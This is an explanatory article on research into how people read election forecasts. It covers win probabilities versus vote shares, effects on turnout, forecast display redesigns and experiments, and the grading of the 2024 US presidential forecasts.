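In *High Chances and Close Margins*, Urminsky, Shen and Nero (2018) showed participants forecasts that FiveThirtyEight published during the 2016 campaign. They recruited 1,244 Americans in five waves from August to November through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half saw Clinton's chance of winning and estimated her forecast vote share, while the other half saw the vote share and estimated the chance. The researchers asked for FiveThirtyEight's figure rather than the participant's own prediction because people's hopes tend to affect their predictions.

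Both groups made the same errors as the Pew panellists. The first group saw an average chance of winning of 75% and guessed a vote share of 60.6%, when the site's figure was 52.5%. The second group saw an average vote share of 52.7% and guessed a 59% chance of winning, when the site's figure was 74%. Both errors appeared in each of the five waves.

A 52.7% vote share and a 74% chance of winning are equivalent if σ is about 4 points, so the 4.48 points Westwood and colleagues used was realistic for a forecast made in the months before a presidential election. Their 87% chance of winning was reasonable for a candidate on 55% of the vote, and their mistake was the 2-point margin of error.

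FiveThirtyEight's two numbers described different events, since the chance referred to the electoral college and the share to the national vote. The public may also have been right and the site wrong. To avoid these problems, Urminsky and colleagues used marbles instead of elections in their last experiment. The 197 participants considered a jar of 99 red and green marbles, in which every possible number of red ones was equally likely. Someone had drawn 20 marbles, putting each back before taking the next, and a statistician had worked out what the draw implied. Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives exact answers here. If 12 of the 20 were red, there should be 18 more red marbles than green in the jar, and the chance that red is in the majority is 81%.

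Participants saw one of those two figures and estimated the other, with a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy. They made the usual errors in all four draws tested, overestimating the margin when they saw the chance and underestimating the chance when they saw the margin. Polling error, the electoral college and party loyalty could not have caused these errors.

The format of a forecast can also affect how much people bet. In another experiment, 418 people could bet up to $5 on an upcoming basketball game. When one team was a strong favourite, people who saw its 91% chance of winning bet $2.39 more on it than on its opponent, compared with $1.62 more among people who saw the equivalent 14-point spread. In a close game, with a 56% chance or a 1.5-point spread, the format made no clear difference.

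The largest test on a real election comes from France. In *The Effects of Forecasts on the Accuracy and Precision of Expectations*, Barnfield, Phillips and colleagues (2025) surveyed 2,934 voters in the first week of April 2022, just before the first round of the presidential election. They showed people The Economist's forecast as vote shares, as probabilities, in words such as "very likely", or in some combination of these, and showed some people no forecast. The probabilities were for reaching the second round, a run-off between the top two candidates.

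The control group, which saw no forecast, overestimated how many votes the candidates would get. Seeing vote shares corrected this, while seeing probabilities made it worse. People who saw only the vote shares expected Emmanuel Macron to get almost 5 points less than the control group did, and people who saw only the probabilities expected him to get about 5 points more. The two effects cancelled out in people who saw both. Probabilities also widened the range of results that people thought possible for Macron and for Marine Le Pen, his main rival. The verbal version had little effect.

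The French experiment also found that probabilities helped participants identify the two candidates who would reach the run-off. Vote shares helped too, and the two formats together helped most. People learned most about the quantity they had seen. Readers need the vote share to know how many votes a candidate will get, but adding the probability helps them judge who will win.

### Silver's objection

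According to an article by Messing for the political science site Good Authority (2018), Nate Silver disputed the conclusion that win probabilities mislead people, arguing that they give people a better sense of a race than vote shares do. He objected that the study shows readers are underconfident. People who saw an 87% chance put it at 70%, so they thought the race was closer than the forecast implied. People who saw the vote share put the chance at 60%, which is even further from the forecast.

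The Pew Research Center, defending the study, conceded that it does not show that forecasts lead voters to overestimate a candidate's chance of winning. Messing, also defending it, agreed that probabilities convey "slightly better" whether a candidate will win. He replied that the paper is about confusion, and that people can be confused and still end up accurate. As evidence he cited people mixing up win probability with vote share, and the 17-point error that remained even when people had just read the right answer. In Good Authority he added that the answers were still far from accurate. This doesn't answer Silver, who claimed only that readers of probabilities did better.

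Underconfidence may not be a mistake. The panellists answered after the 2016 election, when they had good reason to distrust a figure like 87%, and Westwood and colleagues suggest this as one explanation. Someone who remembers the 98% and 99% forecasts for Clinton is being sensible if they read "87%" and answer "70%". But people who had seen both the probability and the vote share gave lower chances than those who had seen only the probability, and anchoring on the vote share explains that difference better than distrust of forecasters does.

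The two sides rely on different answers from the same people. After seeing a win probability of 87%, readers overestimated the vote share and underestimated the chance of winning. Which error matters for turnout depends on which belief people act on when they decide whether to vote. If they consider the likely margin, the probability misleads them into thinking their vote is not needed. If they consider who is likely to win, it moves them towards the forecaster's view, and any fall in turnout comes from better information. In both cases, people who see the probability think the race is less close than people who see the vote share do. Silver's objection therefore does not undermine the prediction of lower turnout, but it makes it harder to attribute the lower turnout to confusion.

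### A game with a price on voting

Political scientists have a simple model of the decision to vote, which William Riker and Peter Ordeshook set out in 1968. A person votes if

P × B + D > C,

where P is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is the benefit if the preferred side wins, D is the satisfaction of doing one's duty and C is the cost in time and trouble. In a large electorate P is close to zero, so strictly the closeness of the race should hardly matter. In practice people seem to treat P as a rough feeling that their vote might count. Westwood and colleagues reasoned that a confident forecast takes this feeling away.

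Asking people whether they intend to vote is a poor test of whether forecasts affect turnout, because people can say yes and then not vote. About 93% of the Pew panellists said that they would vote in the imaginary race, whatever forecast they had seen. Four days before the 2016 election, Urminsky and colleagues showed 226 people either Clinton's 64% chance of winning or her 51.5% predicted vote share, and also found no significant effect on voting intentions. People did react more strongly to the chance as good or bad news. The null result is uninformative because the sample was so small. If 85% of each half intended to vote, the difference between the halves would have a standard error of nearly 5 points.

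In Westwood and colleagues' second study, 1,171 people recruited online each played five rounds of a voting game, producing 5,845 usable decisions. Players started with $15. In each round the computer put them on one of two teams, polled them on whether they meant to vote, and then showed them a win probability and a vote share for their team. Voting cost $1 and supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. The forecasts were random numbers, but players believed the researchers had calculated them from the poll and earlier games.

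Players voted less often the further the win probability was from 50% in either direction. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% interval 1.8 to 5.1) when the probability was 20 points from 50%, such as a 70% chance, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The vote share had no detectable effect.

Voting fell by an estimated 0.17 points for each point the win probability moved from even, and by 0.13 for each point the vote share did, which is almost the same rate. The effect of vote share was undetectable largely because it never moved more than 10 points from even, while the probability moved up to 49. Real forecasts also differ in this way, since a few points of vote share correspond to many points of probability. By the conversion in the first study, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote has an 87% chance of winning. At the estimated rates, showing the vote share would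 lower voting by less than 1 point, while showing the probability would lower it by about 6.

A more serious weakness is that every player saw both a win probability and a vote share. The game shows that people vote less when the probability they see is more extreme, but with no group that saw only vote shares, it cannot show whether people who see probabilities vote less than people who don't. A player who reads that their team has an 80% chance of winning has little reason to look at the share, but a voter who sees only the share may pay attention to it.

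The game also differs from an election in its incentives. The gap between winning and losing was $4, so paying $1 to vote made financial sense only for a player with more than a one-in-four chance of deciding the result. Such a chance is very rare in all but the smallest groups, so players who abstained after an extreme forecast were saving money. To check whether people were working out these odds, Westwood and colleagues told new players how many others were in their group. This did not change the result in groups of about 32 to 512 or in groups of 4 to 21, so players seem to have followed a rough feeling that a vote might count. Scores on a numeracy test did not predict who responded to the forecasts either, so it is doubtful that Galesic's remedy of explaining the numbers more carefully would protect turnout. The researchers called for field experiments, and a later voting task had a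 different result.

### Turnout in real elections

Outside the laboratory, the clearest evidence comes from voters who could see exit polls before they voted. Before a change in French law, some overseas territories voted after exit polls from mainland France had made the result public. *Exit Polls, Turnout, and Bandwagon Voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimates that knowing the exit polls cut turnout there by about 11 percentage points. In the 2017 run-off, Belgian and Swiss media released exit polls that French media could not legally publish before voting ended. *Exit polls and voter turnout in the 2017 French elections* puts the fall in turnout after the release at 3 to 4 points. These figures are better read as an upper limit on the effect of a forecast, because an exit poll that points to a clear winner leaves almost no uncertainty, while a forecast of 85% leaves the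 underdog about one chance in seven.

Ordinary polls also seem to affect turnout. *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout* (Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues, 2024) uses the release dates of national polls before Swiss referenda and daily counts of postal votes in the canton of Geneva. Turnout rose sharply just after the release of a closer poll, and the effect was largest where newspapers covered the polls most. In Britain, *Opinion Polls, Turnout and the Demand for Safe Seats* (2024) finds that turnout falls when national polls point to an uncompetitive general election, especially in constituencies that people think are safe. Many governments restrict polls before a vote, partly because they worry about effects on turnout. Good Authority cites a 2012 report in which 38 of 83 countries had blackout periods.

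In a randomized experiment reported in *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed voters polls that made a race look either close or not close. The polls changed voters' beliefs about the race but not turnout. A much larger experiment during the 2014 elections for state governors also found little effect. Westwood and colleagues discount null results like this because the messages went out on postcards, which people may never have read. That may explain the result of the larger experiment, but not that of the first, where the polls did change voters' beliefs. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on assumptions about how far the polls moved those beliefs.

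Biggers, Hendry and Huber (2024), in *Messages Designed to Increase Perceived Electoral Closeness Increase Turnout*, tested telephone messages in seven states. Some messages described a class of contests as decided by few votes, and others described it as decided by more. Those that said few votes raised turnout, and by more than a standard reminder to vote did. So perceived closeness probably affects turnout, by an amount that varies a lot with how the information reaches people. None of these studies showed voters a win probability, so linking forecasts to turnout requires combining their results with the experiments on how people read forecasts.

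Forecasts could have caused Clinton's defeat in 2016 only if they kept more of her supporters at home than of Trump's. Westwood and colleagues give two reasons to think that they did. Seeing a probability raised the certainty of readers whose candidate led more than it lowered the certainty of readers whose candidate trailed. Forecasts were also more prominent in media with liberal audiences, such as the cable channel MSNBC. But they found no sign in their game that players on the leading team were more likely to stop voting than players on the trailing one. The Swiss evidence suggests the opposite effect, because close polls there raised the underdog's share of the vote. If lopsided polls lower that share, they mostly discourage the underdog's supporters, who in 2016 were Trump's.

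A rough calculation shows how large any effect on turnout in 2016 might have been. In the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey, just over 30% of Democrats that year expected a candidate to "win by quite a bit", the most in any election since 2000. Over the decades, people with that expectation have been about 2.5 points less likely to vote. If the expectation caused the whole gap, and nobody would have held it without the forecasts, then Democratic turnout would have been about 0.75 points higher without them, or roughly 1% more votes for Clinton. She lost Pennsylvania by 0.7 points and Wisconsin by 0.8, so she needed about 1.5% more votes in each. She needed only about 0.4% more in Michigan, but winning Michigan alone would not have made her president.

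Both assumptions are generous, since plenty of Democrats would have expected an easy win from the polls alone. But the survey relies on people to report whether they voted, and a gap measured over decades may understate the effect in one unusual year. Messing wrote in Good Authority that neither his team's work nor any other research he knew of could show that forecasts had kept enough Democrats at home to affect the result.

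## FiveThirtyEight's 2020 redesign and experiments on displays and trust

FiveThirtyEight kept publishing win probabilities after 2016, but it placed other material ahead of them. The 2016 page led with percentages, and its main chart was a line tracking each candidate's chance from day to day. The interviewer in Study Hall's *Q+A* (2020) remembered that line as addictive and a bit like a heartbeat monitor. FiveThirtyEight published its forecast for the race between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in August 2020. FlowingData's *FiveThirtyEight launches 2020 election forecast* (2020) remarked that it contained few percentages and that the odds sounded "fuzzier".

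### What changed on the page

FiveThirtyEight's 2020 forecast page opened with a grid of small US maps, each showing one possible result. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, described it in The Hill's *There's more than meets the eye in 2020 election forecasts* (2020). Six of the 22 maps showed Trump winning, and readers had to scroll past the whole grid to reach a number. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a chance of about 29%, and 29% of 22 is 6.4. Each map represented about 4.5 points, so a fall from 29% to 27% would not change the grid. That is probably a strength, because a change of two points means almost nothing. Large text next to the grid still read "Biden is favored to win the election", according to Real Life's *What the Chart Wants*.

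Further down, the site gave the chances as counts, a format it had first used in 2018. By the end of the campaign, the page gave Biden 89 wins in 100 and Trump 10, with one tie. Below these figures, a new chart that the team called the "ballswarm" showed 100 dots sampled from 40,000 simulations, each placed according to the winner's margin in the electoral college. The number of dots in a candidate's colour gives that candidate's win probability, and their positions show how lopsided the wins are. Showing both in one chart might help the many readers who confuse the chance of winning with the size of the win.

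A cartoon fox called Fivey appeared in the margin with signs that explained how to read the charts and reminded people that unlikely things happen. One sign read, "some of the bars represent really weird outcomes, but you never know!"

The designers were reacting to how readers had received the 2016 forecast. Anna Wiederkehr, a designer on the project, wrote that people who had spent time with that forecast thought it gave a fairly accurate picture, while those who had looked only at the headline numbers "thought we bungled it". Her colleague Jasmine Mithani told Study Hall that election years bring many readers who don't normally visit the site. The team therefore built a single scrolling page that worked as a story, with the fox as a guide. They used him to present information that they would otherwise have had to fit in elsewhere. The most common complaint about the fox was that he was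 infantilising.

The team's entry for the Information is Beautiful Awards, *FiveThirtyEight's 2020 Election Forecast*, describes more than six months of work by over twenty people and presents the ballswarm as a remedy for "frequent misinterpretation". Mithani said that research on how people perceive numbers had guided many of the decisions. Neither she nor the entry reported a test of whether readers understood the new page better than the old one.

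### The Economist's displays

The Economist published its first statistical forecast of a US presidential race in 2020, and it also led with counts, giving Biden a 5 in 6 chance in the summer. *The Backstory to "Swaying the Public"* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports that by the end the page gave his chance as "better than 19 in 20 or 97%".

The Economist's main chart plotted each candidate's expected vote share over the campaign, with a shaded band for the 95% interval and the individual polls on the same scale. Readers could also click on a state to see how strongly the model tied its result to those of other states. Gelman and colleagues, two of whom worked on this forecast, consider vote shares the best way to understand a forecast's uncertainty. But in the Pew panel experiment described in the previous section, readers who saw only a vote share thought the race much closer than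 it was, which suggests that The Economist's chart needed the odds printed above it.

For the German election of September 2021, The Economist dropped the odds from the top of the page. It showed each party's likely number of seats as a shaded bar, darker where a result was more probable. To produce the bars, the model simulated the election many times, shifting the parties' vote shares by amounts typical of past polling errors. Jessica Hullman reviewed the display on Gelman's blog that August and called it bold because it gave no headline probability or favourite. She pointed out that FiveThirtyEight's ballswarm still made it very easy to read off the chance of winning. She also wanted The Economist to state what probability each shade stood for.

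Forecasters can leave out a win probability more easily in Germany than in the United States. German parties usually have to form coalitions, so it isn't obvious what counts as winning, and The Economist's model pointed to three possible governments.

Hullman knew of only one experiment on removing the central estimate from a range, which she had run with Alex Kale and Matthew Kay. Participants saw their likely scores in a game with and without an advantage, then decided whether to pay for it. Shaded intervals with no average marked led to the least biased decisions when the scores varied a lot, but adding the average made little difference overall. Whichever chart they saw, many people judged the gap between the two distributions by eye and converted it into a probability, so hiding the central estimate may change less than its advocates hope.

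### Objections to the new displays

Gelman and colleagues approved of showing a forecast in several ways but had doubts about each element. Counts work well for diseases, where 600 of 10,000 people can actually test positive, but they are more awkward for an election, which happens only once. Readers of the ballswarm might wonder who picked its 100 dots. The page also still had a line chart that showed win probabilities more precisely than the polls could support. There was no clear basis for deciding how strong the fox's warnings should be, because they were about uncertainty that the model could not measure. They thought the fox would be more useful if he explained why something was unknown.

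The new charts also helped outsiders find a fault in the model. In September 2020, FiveThirtyEight's 95% interval for Biden's vote share in Florida ran from 42% to 60%, although he was polling at 52% there. The model also gave Trump a 30% chance of losing the presidency if he won California. Both figures are implausible. A Trump win in California, for example, would almost certainly be part of a national landslide.

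Gelman's team traced both to the same cause: FiveThirtyEight's model linked the errors in different states too weakly. Weakly linked errors mostly cancel out across fifty states, so a modeller has to widen the range in every state to get a sensible national range, and Florida ends up with an interval 18 points wide. The team had also revised its own forecast that summer, because it gave Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote, which they thought was too high. They fixed bugs and strengthened the links between states, but the figure fell only to 98%.

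### Reasons to show more or less uncertainty

No one can tell from a few elections whether a forecaster is slightly overconfident or underconfident, so motives other than accuracy can influence the probabilities. Gelman and colleagues describe some motives for erring in each direction.

Bold forecasts attract readers because most just want to know who will win. A forecaster is like a car mechanic, who keeps more customers by giving a confident diagnosis than by admitting doubt. Being wrong may do a forecaster little harm. Sam Wang, whose site had put Clinton's chance at 98% or more, was explaining the polls in The New York Times soon after the 2016 election. The cartoonist Scott Adams had given Trump a 98% chance of a landslide. Trump won, but not by a landslide, and Adams boasted of his new followers.

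Forecasters have reason to be cautious when a bold miss would hurt their reputation more than a bold success would help it. A forecaster who publishes only 50% intervals, for example, may be tempted to widen them until they catch the result 70% of the time, because results outside an interval look like failures. Silver wrote that he thought it appropriate to make "fairly conservative choices", especially about extreme outcomes. FiveThirtyEight's own record fits that description, since political events it gave a 20% chance had happened 14% of the time, and those it gave an 80% chance had happened 88% of the time. The record covers few election years, so it is weak evidence. But the site's sports forecasts showed no such gap, and sports bettors are more at ease with odds than voters are.

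In 2020, small differences in expected vote share and uncertainty led to quite different chances of a Biden win. In September, The Economist expected Biden to get 54% of the two-party vote, with a standard deviation of about 2 points. FiveThirtyEight expected 53%, with a standard deviation of 3 points. If Biden needed 51.7% to win the electoral college, a normal distribution gives him an 87% chance under the first forecast and 67% under the second. The published figures were 87% and 71%. Gelman's team saw no easy way to choose between the two forecasts, which used essentially the same information.

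In The Hill, Hullman suggested that the new emphasis on uncertainty could help forecasters avoid blame, and she thought FiveThirtyEight's tighter race looked strategic. Displaying a 29% chance more clearly doesn't make the forecast less accurate, and it protects the forecaster only by telling readers something true. Moving the probability towards 50% to avoid blame would make the forecast worse. Outsiders could not tell whether FiveThirtyEight had done that, because an honest modeller might also choose a standard deviation of 3 points after 2016.

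Biden won, as forecast, so the election did not test the redesign in the situation it was built for, an apparent miss. It was left to experiments to test whether a good display keeps people's trust after one.

### Four displays in the 2022 midterms

In *Swaying the Public* (2023), Yang, Cai, Hullman, Kay and colleagues built a forecasting site for the 2022 state governor elections and randomly assigned each visitor one of four displays.

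They had first drawn over 40 prototypes and tried ten on 13 people. As Yang and colleagues recount in the *Backstory* paper, participants confused win probability with vote share and took the dots for real things. Twelve of the 13 thought that a dot was a vote, a district, a poll or something similar. The final charts therefore carried notes such as "1 dot = 1 election outcome". All four displays used the same model:

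- **Single dotplot:** 100 equally likely outcomes as dots on one scale, with one party's wins to the left of the middle and the other's to the right. This is a quantile dotplot, close to FiveThirtyEight's ballswarm.
- **Double dotplot:** a separate set of dots for each candidate's vote share.
- **Shaded intervals:** a bar for each candidate, covering 95% of outcomes and darker where results were more likely, much like The Economist's German chart.
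- **Plinko:** an animation in which balls bounce down through rows of pegs and pile up at the bottom. A more uncertain forecast has a taller board.

The researchers recruited 1,327 people in 15 states, mostly ones with close contests, for a three-part survey. In the first part, participants described their feelings and how much they trusted election forecasts. In the second, from 27 October to election day, 1,020 of them viewed the forecast for their own state. In the third, about a week after the vote, 884 returned and saw the result marked on the same display.

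People's trust rose after they saw a forecast. On a seven-point scale covering accuracy, reliability and similar qualities, it rose by 0.50 points where the forecast favoured a Democrat and by 0.82 where it favoured a Republican. The researchers asked about election forecasts in general in the first round and about one particular forecast in the second, so part of the rise may come from the change of question. Where a Democrat was ahead, people also felt more positive by 0.35 points, less negative by 0.30, and more surprised.

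The displays differed only slightly in their effects, but the shaded intervals generally had the strongest effects on emotion, trust and intention to vote, especially where a Republican was the favourite. People who saw them rated their intention to vote 0.78 points higher than people who saw the single dotplot (95% interval 0.31 to 1.30), probably because two overlapping bars make a race look close. Of the 258 responses about voting from people who saw the intervals, 76 mentioned that votes count in close races, compared with 30 of 264 for the single dotplot. The forecasts came from the same model, so the drawing itself probably created some of the impression of closeness. The study did not check who actually voted.

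The single dotplot, the clearest chart, produced wider gaps between Democrats and Republicans in emotion and trust than the double dotplot, which confused people most. The researchers suspect that when people grasp a chart easily, they can also easily connect it with what they already believe. Plinko conveyed uncertainty to some people, but others found a game of bouncing balls unscientific.

Only one of the 33 forecasts, the one for Nevada, had the wrong winner. After the election, participants there rated their trust 0.28 points lower on a seven-point scale than the researchers' model estimates they would have after a correct forecast. They also felt worse and more surprised. The drop in trust is small, and it comes from one state with few participants. The researchers had hoped to compare several wrong forecasts.

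When people explained their trust or distrust, only 8 of 905 responses judged the forecast by the probability it had given. Before the election, the most common reason for trusting the forecast was that it agreed with what people already thought (25% of responses). Afterwards, it was that the forecast had matched the result (38%). About one in ten responses before the election attributed a bad motive to the site, such as wanting to influence votes. Partial records of mouse movements suggest that more than 60% of visitors may never have scrolled down to the explanation of the method.

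Yang and colleagues declined to recommend any display, because a design that changes emotions and trust might change an election.

### Trust over ten simulated elections

In an experiment, researchers can simulate as many forecast misses as they need. For *In Dice We Trust* (2024), Yang, Mortenson and colleagues invented a 2028 presidential race between a Democrat called Davis and a Republican called Roberts. They simulated it many times and put the forecasts on a professional-looking website. The 498 participants came from swing states. In 2020, a third had voted for Biden, a third had voted for Trump and a third had not voted.

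In each of ten elections, participants saw a forecast, decided whether to vote, learned the result, rated the site and chose which of several sites to use next time. The sites differed only in the display at the top. Davis's chances of winning ranged from 5% to 94%. The favourite lost twice, close to the average of about 2.5 losses expected if the probabilities were correct.

The researchers ran three experiments, each with different displays. The "Text" display gave the odds as counts, such as "wins 85 in 100 outcomes", with a range of electoral votes.

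| Experiment | Participants | Displays chosen for the last election |
|---|---|---|
| First | 300 | Text 44%, dotplot 37%, intervals 18% |
| Second | 119 | Dotplot 66%, Plinko 34% |
| Third | 79 | Text 56%, dotplot 44% |

This choice is partly a matter of taste, although the researchers call it behavioural trust. Every site used the same model, so none could be more accurate than another. Yet 22% of participants said accuracy had guided their choice, while others cited being able to understand the display (19%) or liking it (15%). Participants rated the forecasts' accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness at around 5 out of 7, with little difference between displays.

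Whether a forecast turned out to be correct mattered more than its design. In the first experiment, a correct forecast made people 14 percentage points more likely to choose the dotplot again (95% interval 3 to 24). Forecasting a win for the participant's own candidate often helped too. Judging a probability by whether one forecast came true counted against forecasts that were working as they should.

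The researchers tried to counter the habit by marking the actual result on the forecast, to show that it was among the outcomes the model had included. This did little on average and sometimes lowered the ratings, perhaps by reminding people of the mistake. It may have had little effect because the game rewarded only picking winners, so a participant who had lost money on a 65% favourite gained nothing by learning that the loss was unsurprising.

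Participants voted more often when their own candidate had a better chance of winning. With the dotplot, the typical supporter voted about 9% of the time when the candidate had a 15% chance and 97% of the time when the candidate had an 85% chance. By contrast, in the voting game in the previous section, people did not vote when the forecast was lopsided in either direction.

The payments explain most of the difference. Voting cost one point, and a voter then gained five points if the candidate won or lost two if the candidate lost. A person who abstained gained three or lost two. Voting therefore left people one point better off than abstaining after a win and one point worse off after a loss. Because the researchers had fixed the results in advance, voting was simply an even-money bet on the candidate, worth taking whenever the chance of winning was above 50%. One participant described exactly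 this rule. The finding shows that people used the probabilities, but it is not evidence about turnout, and Yang and colleagues warn against generalising from it.

They recommend starting with a short text and offering a dotplot to readers who like charts. This is close to what FiveThirtyEight did in 2020 and 2022. In an unplanned analysis of the first experiment, Democrats slightly preferred the dotplot, and other participants preferred text.

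### Changing the number to suit the reader

The most radical idea in this research is to leave the chart alone and change the forecast that it shows. Yang, Hedayati and Kay, in *Subjective Probability Correction for Uncertainty Representations* (2023), start from the claim that people can repeat a probability accurately and still act on a different one. They model the relationship as

p(acted on) = Φ(α + β × Φ⁻¹(p(true)))

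where Φ turns a number of standard deviations into a probability and Φ⁻¹ does the reverse. The intercept α allows for an overall lean towards or away from the candidate. The slope β sets the kind of distortion. If it is above 1, people push probabilities towards 0% or 100%, and if it is below 1, they pull them towards 50%.

In their illustration, a candidate has a 28% chance and people act as if it were 11%. With α at zero, a slope of about 2.1 reproduces this. On the normal curve, 28% lies 0.58 standard deviations below the mean, multiplying by 2.1 gives 1.22, and Φ(−1.22) is 11%. To cancel the distortion, the designer divides 0.58 by 2.1 instead, which gives a displayed probability of about 39%. Readers who see 39% should then act as if the chance were 28%. The published illustration uses 37%.

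The researchers estimated the distortion by having 306 people bet on made-up Senate races, then showed corrected forecasts to 603 more. The average gap between the true probabilities and the ones people acted on fell from 0.13 to 0.054 for text and from 0.092 to 0.064 for histograms.

When Yang's group applied the method to the simulated presidential races, they set α to zero so that the correction would treat both parties alike. They measured slopes of 1.55 for intervals, 2.02 for the dotplot and 2.14 for text, each from about 50 people. Participants liked text best and intervals least, so the most popular format was also the one that led others to act with the most unwarranted certainty. Clear, simple displays may be attractive partly because they make the outcome look certain.

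In those races the correction had only a small effect on trust. It would also require a news site to publish probabilities it did not believe. At a slope of 2.02, a true chance of 85% appears as about 70%, so anyone who checked the site's record would find its forecasts badly underconfident. The researchers added a note telling readers that the range shown was about twice as wide as the model's.

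The correction also assumes the opposite distortion from the one in survey answers. In the Pew panel experiment, people who saw an 87% chance put it at 70% on average, which corresponds to a slope of about 0.46. The correction would make matters worse for such readers, because a true 87% would appear as 70% and they would read that as about 60%. Both measurements could be right, since someone may call a candidate's chance 70% when asked and still bet as though victory were certain. Bets also reflect how people feel about winning and losing, which the formula counts as belief. Until it is clear whether voters behave more like the bettors or the survey respondents, applying the correction could make readers' estimates less accurate.

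### How newsrooms choose

Few journalists base these choices on experiments. For *How Data Journalists Visualize Uncertainty*, Garro, Wisbar and colleagues (2026) looked through about 900 data-journalism articles from 17 German- and English-language outlets and found only 75 graphics that showed uncertainty visually. They then held a one-day workshop in Hamburg with 11 data journalists from six German newsrooms and one Swiss one.

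The journalists said that they often decided by intuition whether to show uncertainty. Showing it takes extra time for calculation, drawing and explanation, so it is more likely to appear in long projects than in daily news. They worried that a crowded chart would drive readers away or make the reporting look unreliable. For polls, they tended to use simple devices, such as an average followed by its range in brackets. They judged success by clicks, reader comments and how many people reached the end, none of which shows whether anyone understood the chart.

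One team avoided drawing attention to overlapping ranges in a poll graphic because it wanted to show that the conservative CDU/CSU was ahead of the right-wing AfD. Overlapping ranges can mislead readers into seeing a tie when one party is probably ahead. Suppose one party polls 27% and another 24%, each give or take 2.5 points. The ranges overlap, yet if sampling is the only source of error, the first party is ahead with a probability above 90%. The team could have printed the probability that the CDU/CSU was ahead, but that would have brought back the format that caused the trouble in 2016.

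The workshop was small, and its participants volunteered because they already cared about the subject, so typical newsrooms probably show uncertainty less often than theirs do. The participants asked for studies that compare charts with and without uncertainty. Neither Northwestern experiment made this comparison, because every display in both showed uncertainty in some form.

Specialist sites have more time to work on how they display forecasts. The polling site 50+1 opens its forecast for the 2026 midterms with a chart in which each small square represents one simulated election, stacked above the number of seats a party wins. A note explains what a single square means. The designer had the idea at FiveThirtyEight in 2024, after turning over a Galton board and watching the balls fall through the pegs and settle into a bell curve. The Plinko display is based on the same device.

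## The 2024 US presidential election and the difficulty of grading forecasts

Nate Silver and FiveThirtyEight had parted by 2024. Disney, which owned the site through ABC News, cut the site's staff in April 2023, and Nieman Lab's *Disney is shrinking FiveThirtyEight and Nate Silver and his models are leaving* (2023) reported that Silver would leave when his contract ended that summer. He moved his presidential model to a newsletter, Silver Bulletin. FiveThirtyEight, by then called 538, hired G. Elliott Morris, who had worked on The Economist's 2020 forecast, to build a new one. Both models forecast the race between Donald Trump and Vice President Kamala Harris.

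### The final forecasts

On election day, 5 November, the two models gave almost the same forecast. Harris won 40,012 of Silver's 80,000 simulations, or 50.015%, according to Salon's *Nate Silver's final forecast* (2024). Morris (2024), in *538's final forecasts for the 2024 election*, gave her a 50.33% chance of winning, Trump 49.45% and a tie in the electoral college 0.22%. He warned that slightly different polls or model settings could easily have moved her figure by a point either way.

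Other forecasts leaned slightly towards one candidate. Split Ticket's *Our Final Forecast* (2024) called the race a toss-up but narrowly preferred Harris's position. *US elections DDHQ leans slightly to Trump in final forecast*, from the financial-markets news service MNI, compared Decision Desk HQ's forecast with several rivals. The boldest came from the site CNalysis, which gave Harris about a 70% chance. MNI suspected that CNalysis had extrapolated from a late poll showing a surge to Harris among women in Iowa, a state Trump won by 13 points.

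Donald Trump won the presidency by 312 electoral votes to 226 and carried all seven swing states. The table shows how the forecasts scored on that single result.

| Forecaster | Harris's win probability | Brier score after Trump's win |
|---|---|---|
| CNalysis | 69.8% | 0.49 |
| The Economist | 56% | 0.31 |
| Silver Bulletin | 50.0% | 0.25 |
| 538 | 50% | 0.25 |
| Enns and co-authors, 100 days before the vote | 25% | 0.06 |

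The winner in the last row is a model by the political scientist Peter Enns and colleagues, based on presidential approval and the economy in each state. ICPSR's *Proven forecasting model predicted Harris loss to Trump in US presidential race* also reports that it called 49 of the 50 states correctly in 2020. Silver made his name with a similar count, but such counts are weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. With only one event to score, the ranking depends only on the probability each forecaster gave Trump.

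An earlier forecast from The Economist, made in early July, can't be graded because Joe Biden, then Trump's opponent, withdrew later that month. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* explains that the model expected Trump to get 51% of the two-party vote but gave him a 75% chance of winning because the Republicans had an advantage in the electoral college. The model made no allowance for a change of candidate, on the assumption that any replacement would do about as well.

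### What an even forecast says

After the election two academics, Ben Recht and Leif Weatherby, wrote that 2024 was the year the forecasters gave up. The forecasters had put the race at 50-50 and led people to expect a very close result, and then Trump won every swing state. Andrew Gelman, who had worked on The Economist's model, replied that nobody accuses the National Weather Service of giving up when it announces a 50% chance of rain, since the evidence is sometimes balanced.

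Part of the complaint still holds. Someone who knew nothing about the race would also have said 50%, so the forecast didn't help with the question most readers were asking. The useful information was in the rest of the forecast, which described what the electoral map might look like.

Gelman's argument about the razor-thin result was stronger, because the forecasters had warned against expecting one. Morris wrote that both candidates were "a normal polling error away from an Electoral College blowout". A 4-point shift towards Harris would give her 319 electoral votes, and the same shift towards Trump would give him 312. In *A final snapshot and House prediction*, the Princeton Election Consortium also expected a less close outcome than the polls showed, in either direction.

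The arithmetic behind these warnings needs only 538's final polling averages, shown here next to the results.

| State | Final polling average | Result | Miss, in Trump's favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Trump +2.1 | Trump +5.5 | 3.4 |
| North Carolina | Trump +0.9 | Trump +3.2 | 2.3 |
| Georgia | Trump +0.8 | Trump +2.2 | 1.4 |
| Nevada | Trump +0.3 | Trump +3.1 | 2.8 |
| Pennsylvania | Harris +0.2 | Trump +1.7 | 1.9 |
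| Wisconsin | Harris +1.0 | Trump +0.9 | 1.9 |
| Michigan | Harris +1.0 | Trump +1.4 | 2.4 |

Morris's model allowed for polls to be off by 3.8 points on average, in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve, that means a standard deviation of about 4.8 points. If each state's error is also independent of the others, Trump's chance of sweeping the seven swing states, each nearly a coin flip, is about 1%, and Harris's is about half that.

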